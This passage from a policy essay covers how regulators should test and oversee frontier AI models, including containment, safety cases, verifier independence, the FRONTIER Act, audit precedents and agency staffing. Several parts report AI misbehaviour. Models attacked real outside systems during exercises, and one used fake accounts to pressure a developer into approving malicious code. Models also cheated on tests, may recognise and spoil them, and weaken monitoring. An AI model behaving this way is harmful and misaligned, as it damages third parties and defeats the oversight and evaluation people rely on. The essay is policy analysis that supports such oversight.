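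Other incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

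Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a batch of transcripts which that search missed. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. Establishing what the tests had done took a very large search, which a small agency might not have been able to carry out.

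The models' belief that they were in a simulation explains only part of this. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked them. The company thinks the models stuck to their assigned exercise, never hid what they did and would be unlikely to act this way in ordinary use. This offers some reassurance to users, but less to the owners of the attacked systems.

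Government testers have had the same problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the background to the 9 bad runs out of 43. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it usually did in such tests, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5, among other things, used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

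An agency that tests dangerous models therefore needs containment. Before each run, it should check that the test environment is closed, and it needs a way to stop the model if that check was wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

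Testing a model in a sealed imitation of the internet is safer than testing it on the real one, but missing pages and odd replies may make the test easier for the model to detect. Agencies will have to build convincing imitations and accept that some results will be less realistic. The law should also make clear who compensates outsiders if a compulsory test damages their systems.

### Before and after the test

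A test just before public release comes too late to cover a developer's internal use of a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, also covers an unreleased system called "Model 2". On 15 July this was the company's most capable model, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Only the company's own staff could use it, so a test tied to public release would not have covered it.

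One option is to test a model before its developer begins using it. Anthropic has a review for this stage, and a law could require something similar. The model may still change a good deal after such an early test, so the test works best as a short check for serious dangers, with the full evaluation later.

Another response is to assess the whole company at regular intervals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) piloted this by examining the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a later progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments more promising than testing a single model when it is released to the public. They are better suited to models used internally because they do not depend on a public release. However, a company may start using a much stronger model between assessments, so a sudden jump in capability should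 trigger an extra one.

A test before release can become outdated when the developer updates the model. METR examined Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had been released, and it cheated at a different rate from Fable 5.1. A result from June is therefore weak evidence about a product in November. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing systems at intervals throughout their life, and a law can require new tests after material changes.

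Monitoring after release can catch problems that tests missed, since real users try far more things than testers do, but it has gaps too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that guards against chemical and biological misuse. A safeguard gives no protection while it isn't running, even if it passed every test before launch.

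Monitoring may also become harder. Developers often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening in AISI's tests before release. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how audits before release, monitoring in use and investigations after an incident could become more difficult. Monitoring is still worth requiring, but an agency should not accept weak tests on the assumption that monitoring will make up for them.

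None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. An agency can still test the model again and warn hospitals or water companies about what it finds, but the test before publication has to cover what others might do with the model afterwards. Testers should retrain the model to remove its safeguards, give it the tools an attacker would use, and then evaluate that version.

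### Judging the whole safety argument

No single test can show that a model is safe enough, so an agency can ask the developer for a complete argument that it is, and have experts look for weak points. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report makes an argument of this kind. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers, and it lists the argument's limitations.

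This is better than a score because a critic can dispute each claim separately. For example, METR objected to the survey in the February report, and a bare rating of "very low" would have hidden the miscounted answer. A developer can also supply facts that no test would reveal. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered METR's "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

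The parts of an argument can fail together. Suppose a developer relies on three pieces of evidence, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong only once in 1,000 cases. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the model recognises tests well enough to spoil all three, the chance that they are all wrong rises to about 5 percent, roughly fifty times higher. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both its claim about hidden abilities and its claim about unknown misalignment. Reviewers should therefore ask which assumptions several claims share, and look for evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves in a test, such as security controls that would work even against a hostile model.

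### What to use a test for

Because of these limits, a test cannot certify that a model is safe. An agency cannot honestly declare that a frontier model has no dangerous abilities, that it will behave as well in use as it did in the laboratory, or that next month's version will be as safe as this one. A single pass mark for loss-of-control risk would be especially misleading, because there is no agreement on what to measure.

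Testing can find faults and get them fixed without finding every fault. AISI reported real weaknesses to OpenAI in 2025, even if it missed others. Test results can also prompt developers to take precautions. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI could see that the model had become more dangerous without knowing the upper limit of its capabilities. Comparisons between models remain useful for the same reason, provided the test conditions match and the models perform equally close to their full ability.

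Tests of narrow products are more reliable. The start-up's CV tool does one job, and experts can test it on thousands of applications much like those employers will give it. They may still forget to test how it handles career breaks, but they need not worry that it will behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

A law on frontier models should treat good and bad test results differently. A serious finding is enough to justify holding back a release. A clean result can allow the release to go ahead, but it should not protect the developer from lawsuits or prevent the agency from acting on later evidence.

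## Who should do the testing and supervise it

A tester who doesn't look very hard can honestly report finding no problems, so the value of such a report depends on who chose the testers, who pays them and who checks their work. A legislature also has to decide whether the testing should be supervised by one AI agency or by existing regulators, each in its own field.

### Government, private verifier or developer

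Developers test their own models even when no rule requires it, because they need to know whether the models work. It is harder to decide who should test them again.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares nine auditing systems in risky fields, including aviation, medical devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where auditors needed sensitive information or expensive tests. Private auditors did more where there were too many products, of too many kinds, for a public body to check them all, as with radio devices. The table adapts the paper's comparison of four kinds of auditor to frontier models.

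| Who tests | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | Strong on weapons and intelligence; has to build up AI skills | Staff can hold security clearances, but need a right to enter the developer's systems | No commercial tie to the developer; open to political pressure | Slow to expand |
| Private verifier appointed by government | Specialists | Depends on clearances | Owes its next job to the agency | Limited by slow public contracting |
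| Private verifier chosen by the developer | Specialists | Depends on clearances and on the developer | Owes its next job to the company it judges | Quick to expand |
| Developer | Knows the model best | Full access to its own systems, little to state secrets | Judges its own product | Already in place |

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for the most serious risks, especially where the tests need inside access to a model. They would leave audits of a company's governance and security, and standard benchmarks that need only the access a customer has, to private firms under public oversight.

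It is sensible for government to test for dangerous capabilities, because some of those tests depend on classified knowledge. Experienced private auditors can check whether a company followed its own safety policy. Whether they should also audit security is less clear, because an auditor who learns how a company guards its model weights also learns how someone might steal them.

The nine cases are limited evidence for the division because Stein and colleagues describe which jobs governments have kept for themselves but do not measure whether the products became safer as a result. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public auditing staff, but they call this a rough first estimate.

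Government testers can report bad results without losing a client, because no developer pays them. That does not by itself make them neutral either. CAISI's older agreements have already changed to suit a new administration, and a government may hope to use the model it is testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would rely mainly on private verifiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. It takes up part of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce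 it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verifier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes cosponsor Scott Franklin as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies".

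A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering the tests it would use, how it would keep them up to date and how it would get faults corrected. A licensed verifier would then work as follows:

- **Access:** the developer gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
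- **Report:** at least every six months, it reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- **Response:** the developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that is enough.
- **Publication:** the developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report.
- **Emergency:** if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

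These assessments cover internal use as well as public release, which is useful because a developer's staff can use a new model long before the public can. But the bill would let a developer launch a model before the verifier reports. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the first licence went to a verifier able to take on a client. Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, developers would probably not need a verifier before mid-2028.

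The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so it would be harder to use export law again as it was used against Fable 5.

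The bill would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. According to the summary, it targets laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

The bill requires verifiers to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might be able to estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but it cannot use technical skill to determine how many new medicines would justify that chance. Elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable, and verifiers should judge only whether a developer stays below that level.

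A bigger weakness is that the developer chooses and pays its verifier. To limit this problem, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, disclosure of funding and yearly reports by Congress's auditors on the verifiers' independence. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved proved to be poorly protected. For the separate compliance audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer could still respond to a strict report by hiring someone else next time.

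Lawsuits would not put much pressure on verifiers either. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and the bill sets a high standard of proof. A careless verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, supports the bill because it expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods. They may well do so, but they would also compete for clients, and an experiment in India shows that this can make auditors less honest.

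### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The system already had the safeguards a legislator would probably think of first. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

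Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Several of the most respected auditors had cut back or left the business because they could not do accurate work at a profit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent experts rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' visits. In the second year, pay also depended on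 accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate third of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate.

The team's later summary, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reports that auditors in the old system found only 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of reports in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked in both systems at once were more truthful about the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

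The plants responded by reducing their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which the summary also gives as 28 percent. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The researchers also doubled government inspections at some plants, from two a year to four. In their preliminary analysis, this did not significantly reduce pollution. The inspectors cited more violations, but a citation was still several steps away from a penalty. An AI agency could likewise double its tests and achieve little if nobody acted on the results.

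The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and rechecks were introduced together, and the higher fee may also have helped. Pollution is also easier to measure than most AI risks. A second engineer can visit the same chimney a few days later and should get a similar reading, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control. The results are a strong reason not to let companies pick their own auditors, but they do not show how accurate AI evaluators would become under a better system.

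### Boeing and the PIP implants

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. For the 737 MAX, it first delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA certified the aircraft four months later. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

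Boeing's employees had noticed some of the problems. The committee staff found several cases in which employees acting for the FAA did not pass on important safety information because no rule required them to. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of these employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight-control software until after the first of the two crashes that the software contributed to.

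The FAA was legally responsible for auditing the 737 MAX but did not do most of the work itself, although Stein and colleagues list aviation among the fields in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of an audit. An overstretched AI agency could gradually give up its work in the same way, accepting one more of the developer's own test results each time a launch date approached. To prevent this, the law should name the tests that the agency must run itself. It should also require a developer's testers to report serious dangers directly to the agency, and it should protect them from dismissal for doing so.

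Public experts can come under pressure too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including on the 737 MAX's rudder cables. An AI agency's managers should have to give written reasons whenever they overrule its testers.

Outside certification also failed at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The notified body TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, but in 2010 it emerged that PIP had been making breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German patient who had her implants removed sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's highest court.

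The court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. According to Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, the body had to act once it saw evidence that a device might break the rules. But an inspector is unlikely to see such evidence in files that a company has prepared for a planned visit. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for makers of many medical devices.

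In its ruling, the court said the purpose of a notified body's role is to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could sue one, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017). A French court had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while German courts had rejected similar claims, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

An AI developer could deceive a verifier in much the same way by providing a version of its model with stronger safeguards than the one it sells. The verifier could catch this by opening ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer and repeating some of its tests on the public version.

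### Assigned evaluators and pooled fees

Congress could fix the FRONTIER Act's weakest point while keeping its licensed verifiers. The Under Secretary would draw a verifier at random from those with the right expertise and no conflict of interest, then pay it a fixed fee from a fund that all covered developers pay into. A developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. The EU already has a similar rule for the outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate models. Stein and colleagues also suggest a pool of auditors whom the authorities appoint according to their expertise, funded by a mix of public money and industry fees.

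The bill already allows the Under Secretary to order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Gujarat's experience suggests doing this at random as well as when something looks wrong. If a verifier wrote four reports a year and softened all of them, and the Under Secretary rechecked one report in five at random, the chance of catching at least one would be about 59 percent in the first year and 83 percent over two years.

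Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but the FRONTIER Act's top tier would have only a few developers, and few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Random assignment would achieve little with only three verifiers to choose from, and if the verifier were replaced every six months, each one would spend much of its time learning how the company works. A three-year appointment that cannot be renewed immediately would be a reasonable compromise.

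Assigned verifiers may also try to please the agency that appoints them, especially if the agency is looking for a reason to act against a company. Letting the developer publish a reply alongside the verifier's report would make this easier to spot.

The CV tool doesn't need any of these arrangements. The start-up can do its own testing, and the market surveillance authority can buy a few randomly chosen hiring tools each year and repeat the makers' tests.

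### One AI agency or several regulators

The AI Act lets member states choose their authorities, within limits. Financial supervisors normally oversee the high-risk AI systems that banks use in their regulated services, and product regulators oversee AI in products such as medical devices.

Spain set up a new agency, AESIA, before the Act became law. The government's 2025 draft law gave AESIA the widest role but left some systems to other authorities, including the data protection authority and the Bank of Spain. The German government preferred to build on the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated energy and telecommunications. Its bill to implement the Act also included plans for a centre within that agency to provide expertise to other authorities, and left AI in financial services to the financial supervisor.

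Under these plans, the start-up would answer to AESIA in Spain and to the Bundesnetzagentur in Germany. If it sold a credit-scoring system to banks instead, it would mostly deal with a financial supervisor in either country. Both countries divide the work among several bodies, so the choice between a new agency and an existing one matters less than it first appears.

Britain has no general AI regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, the medicines regulator, the data protection authority and others apply existing law to AI in their own fields. The AI Security Institute knows the most about testing frontier models but cannot require developers to give it access to them, as Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 showed. The regulators with legal powers have much less of this expertise.

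The best argument for a central body is that few people can do this work. Suppose a country has 30 good evaluators and ten regulators that want them. With three each, no regulator could cover cybersecurity, biology and statistics properly. A single unit of 30 could keep a team for each subject and lend it to whichever regulator had a case. Developers would also avoid having to arrange the same test ten times. The risk is that a central unit would spend all its time on frontier models and neglect hiring tools, so each regulator should be guaranteed a share of the unit's time.

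Sectoral regulators know how people use a product. An AI specialist might confirm that the CV tool treats men's and women's names alike but not think to check how it treats career breaks. Utah's medical board could have brought the same kind of knowledge to the prescription trial. This argument is much weaker for a frontier model, because people use it for almost everything. Neither a medicines regulator nor a financial regulator is an obvious choice to test whether a model can attack a power station.

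The two arguments are largely compatible. A sectoral regulator can decide what it needs to learn about a product and how to act on the results, while a central unit designs and runs the test. One body should have legal authority over frontier models, since no sector covers them. The AI Act already provides for a small version of the central unit: EU testing facilities that give national authorities independent technical advice.

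Splitting the work makes it easier to avoid blame. If the CV tool proved unfair, the regulator could complain that the unit ran the wrong test, and the unit could reply that the regulator asked the wrong question. Both should put their requests and answers in writing so that an investigator can find out who was right.

### Promoting and policing an industry

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought it was lenient with an industry it was trying to build. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and development to a different agency.

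Government bodies that oversee AI often also promote the industry. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, and the FRONTIER Act would put the licensing of verifiers there too. The Commerce Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary about an emergency order but could ignore the advice. The EU's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and also supports European AI companies and research.

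Separating the two jobs helps, but the FAA's history shows it is not enough. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, long before the agency delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. Even a regulator whose only legal aim is safety can depend on companies for information and expertise.

A body that looks only at safety may also be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for the useful products it delays. A government can deal with this by having another department argue publicly for a product's benefits. That is better than asking one official both to promote AI exports and to decide whether a valuable export is too dangerous to sell.

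### Can one body run a sandbox and enforce the law?

A sandbox creates a milder conflict. Firms may hide faults from an official who could later fine them, and an official who helped improve a product may be slow to admit that it is unlawful. But advice is most useful when it comes from the body that will enforce the law. If a separate adviser accepted the 3 percent gap in the CV tool's shortlists and the enforcer later rejected it, the start-up would have wasted its time in the sandbox.

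Britain's FCA and Norway's Datatilsynet both run sandboxes and enforce the law, so one agency can do both. It would work better with different staff and managers for the two jobs, especially since Norwegian inspectors found it hard to switch to giving advice. The enforcement team should see the exit report but not every failed test along the way. The sandbox team should pass on evidence of serious danger at once, and should have no say in how the agency handles later complaints about former participants.

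An authority with five AI specialists can hardly split them into two independent teams, but it could borrow an investigator from another regulator when a complaint involves a firm it has advised.

A waiver sandbox requires more distance between the authority and the companies taking part, because the authority decides whether to lift a rule as well as how to explain it. An AI office that wants to attract companies should not decide alone whether to lift a rule. Utah's requirement that the responsible regulator agree is a good minimum, as long as the regulator consults its own experts first.

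### The NSA's double role

Executive Order 14409 gives the National Security Agency a part in setting the standard for covered models, and the agency's director then applies that standard. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves no outsider with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake.

The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's control, since it shares the job of writing the test with two other agencies. But officials who helped write a test are not the best people to notice what it leaves out. The NSA has another conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it may want early access to the models that are best at hacking.

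The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their government agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to covered models.

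Publishing the criteria is an easy improvement. The research centres would be independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and the NSA itself sponsors one of the proposed candidates, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. This repeats Gujarat's mistake, with a government agency in place of the polluting plant.

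Congress could avoid the problem by having an inspector general choose the assessor and pay it from a separate budget. The assessor should rerun the benchmark on a random sample of models, including some that the NSA decided not to cover, because a model that the NSA wrongly left out would otherwise be unlikely to be checked again.

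## Staff, money, computing power and access

Legal powers and independent testers achieve little if no one is available to examine a model when it arrives. Governments spend very different amounts on this work. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends far less than Britain.

### What agencies have now

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year. The British institute has reported having more than 100 technical staff. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40, fewer than half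 the British number, and leave nothing for computers.

Both countries may soon spend more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which would add £40 million a year if spread over three years. In the United States, Khan estimates that the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. A narrower House bill from Representative Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs.

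An authorisation permits spending, but Congress still has to appropriate the money. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the government's stopgap funding expires on 11 December 2026, with levels for fiscal 2027 still unsettled. Executive Order 14409 has added work, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the new clearinghouse on AI-related security flaws.

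The European Commission has said the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but that includes lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technical specialists. In 2025 the Office sought outside help with evaluations through a tender worth about €9 million. Sandboxes are cheaper. In 2022 Spain and the Commission estimated the budget of the Spanish AI sandbox pilot at about €4.3 million over roughly three years.

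A larger budget would not solve all of CAISI's problems. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director of the centre, which has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. ABC News reports that some people think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. This uncertainty may lead specialists who can easily find work elsewhere to leave.

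### What the money buys

Khan expects specialists' pay and classified computing to cost CAISI more than inference, which means running a finished model. Inference is cheap compared with training, but tests of AI agents can involve long tasks repeated hundreds of times. The British institute ran each model 475 times in its cheating study, which would cost $47,500 per model at an assumed $100 a run. Ten sets of tasks on that scale would cost $475,000, more than the estimated wages, given below, of the people running them. A developer can waive its usual charges, but the agency then depends on the company's generosity for its test results.

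Such gifts can be large. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100 million from the government. The lab will detect and monitor biological threats, so it has less need to criticise its donors than a testing agency would. An agency that judges models should either pay for its own inference or have a legal right to as many runs as it needs.

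Classified computing is harder to buy because testers who want to use secret information about weapons need approved machines, cleared staff and a way to load a company's model without exposing the company's secrets or the government's. OpenAI suggests that CAISI could build its own facilities, share another agency's or contract with a commercial provider. Sharing would probably be quickest, but CAISI would have to compete with the host agency's own work. Khan adds that other agencies need channels for passing secret data to CAISI, and that setting these up may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

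Containment adds the cost of imitation networks and of staff to read the records of each run. The agency can save money on software by using Inspect, the British institute's open-source evaluation framework. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. This leaves a new agency more money for developing new tests and checking results.

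Even a well-funded agency may not get access to the models it needs to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The interruption may explain why it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release.

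### Hiring people whom companies also want

The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement for its top job, *Director AISI*, offers between £100,000 and £162,500 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but leading AI companies pay many senior researchers several times as much. The institute has still recruited strong technical staff, presumably because some people value the mission, early access to models or the chance to influence policy.

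British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in an open competition, but the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* allows time-limited exceptions, including in fields such as AI where the government "simply struggles to recruit". The institute approached the commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were among the most heavily recruited in their fields, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In April 2025 it used an exception to appoint its head of testing for 24 months, according to commission records (2025). Secondments, in which another employer lends a member of staff, count as exceptions even if the person won an open competition.

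OpenAI recommends that CAISI get hiring powers like those Congress gave the CHIPS semiconductor subsidy programme, and that experts from outside government serve temporary "tours of duty" there. Executive Order 14409 tells officials to recruit more cybersecurity specialists through the U.S. Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for limited terms. Khan objects that the CHIPS powers speed up hiring but do not close the pay gap with industry. The agency could close part of that gap with a special pay scale for a few dozen posts. The House bill to put CAISI into law caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too.

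Short appointments bring in people with current knowledge, but they leave just as they become most useful. An agency with 24 testers on two-year terms would lose one a month on average. If each replacement took three months to get a security clearance and learn the work, about three of the 24 testers would be unproductive at any time. Permanent staff should therefore lead the teams and maintain the tests, and temporary specialists should join them for particular subjects.

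Many of the best recruits will come from the companies under review and may want to go back. Khan considers this revolving door almost unavoidable and calls for recusal rules, conflict-of-interest barriers and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's plan doesn't spell out any of these. Testers should sell any shares in developers before they start and not work on their former employer's models for a year or two. They should also have to report job offers immediately and leave any review involving the company that made the offer. A developer should not lend staff to a team that tests its rivals.

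A cooling-off period after government service is harder to get right, because a specialist who can't work in the field for a year may never join the agency. The government could pay people to wait. If 12 testers left each year and each received $125,000, half the annual cost of a tester, this would cost $1.5 million a year. That is expensive for CAISI at its present size, but it would be only 1.5% of a $100 million budget.

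### Thirty reviews a year

Suppose a law covers five developers, each of which releases six covered models a year, and each review takes a team of eight people four weeks. The agency's 30 reviews a year then take 120 team-weeks. After holidays, training and time to write new tests, a team might be available for 44 weeks a year, so the agency needs about 2.7 teams. It hires three, or 24 people, which gives it 132 team-weeks a year.

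This would be enough if developers spaced their releases evenly, but they don't. The independent tester Artificial Analysis noted that Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November 2026, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. Gemini 4 Carbon had come out three weeks earlier for selected users. Suppose Google submits four models to the agency at similar intervals, the first two in weeks 0 and 2. At the assumed average rate, the other four developers together would submit about three models in the same period. The table shows what happens if the agency has 30 days for each review and takes models in the order they arrive.

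| Model | Submitted at week | Review runs | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first | 0 | Weeks 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Developer B | 1 | Weeks 1 to 5 | 0 |
| Google, second | 2 | Weeks 2 to 6 | 0 |
| Developer C | 3 | Weeks 4 to 8 | 5 |
| Google, third (Carbon) | 4 | Weeks 5 to 9 | 5 |
| Developer D | 5 | Weeks 6 to 10 | 5 |
| Google, fourth (Neon) | 7 | Weeks 8 to 12 | 5 |

Four of the seven reviews finish late, even though all three teams were free at the start. Two of the late reviews are for companies that were not part of the rush. Under OpenAI's missed-deadline rule, all four models could go on sale anyway. The delays would be worse if all five developers submitted a model in the same week, because two of them would wait four weeks for a team and get their results eight weeks after submitting.

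Spare teams would greatly reduce the share of models that have to wait for review. According to Erlang C, a standard formula for queues, about 60 percent of models would have to wait with three teams, 26 percent with four and 10 percent with five. These figures assume that models arrive at random through the year, reviews vary in length around an average of four weeks, and teams take no holidays. Developers often respond to each other's launches with their own, so real submissions would probably cluster more than random ones. Five teams is a more realistic number than three, even though some would have no review to do for much of the year. They could use that time to write harder tests and check models already on the market.

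The agency can also shorten some reviews. If Google's second and fourth models differed little from ones the testers had just examined, a one-week check might be enough for each. Three teams would then be enough to finish all seven reviews in the table on time. But the agency would have to decide case by case. Carbon, for example, would need a full review because it scored nine points above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. Requiring developers to give three months' notice of planned releases would also let the agency borrow cleared specialists from other departments before a busy month.

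At $250,000 a person, three teams cost $6 million a year and five cost $10 million, which is CAISI's entire appropriation. Each review would cost between $200,000 and $333,000. If the agency had to pay $500,000 a person to compete with industry, five teams would cost $20 million, the full amount in the House bill. None of these figures includes managers, lawyers, secure computing or the people who develop new tests.

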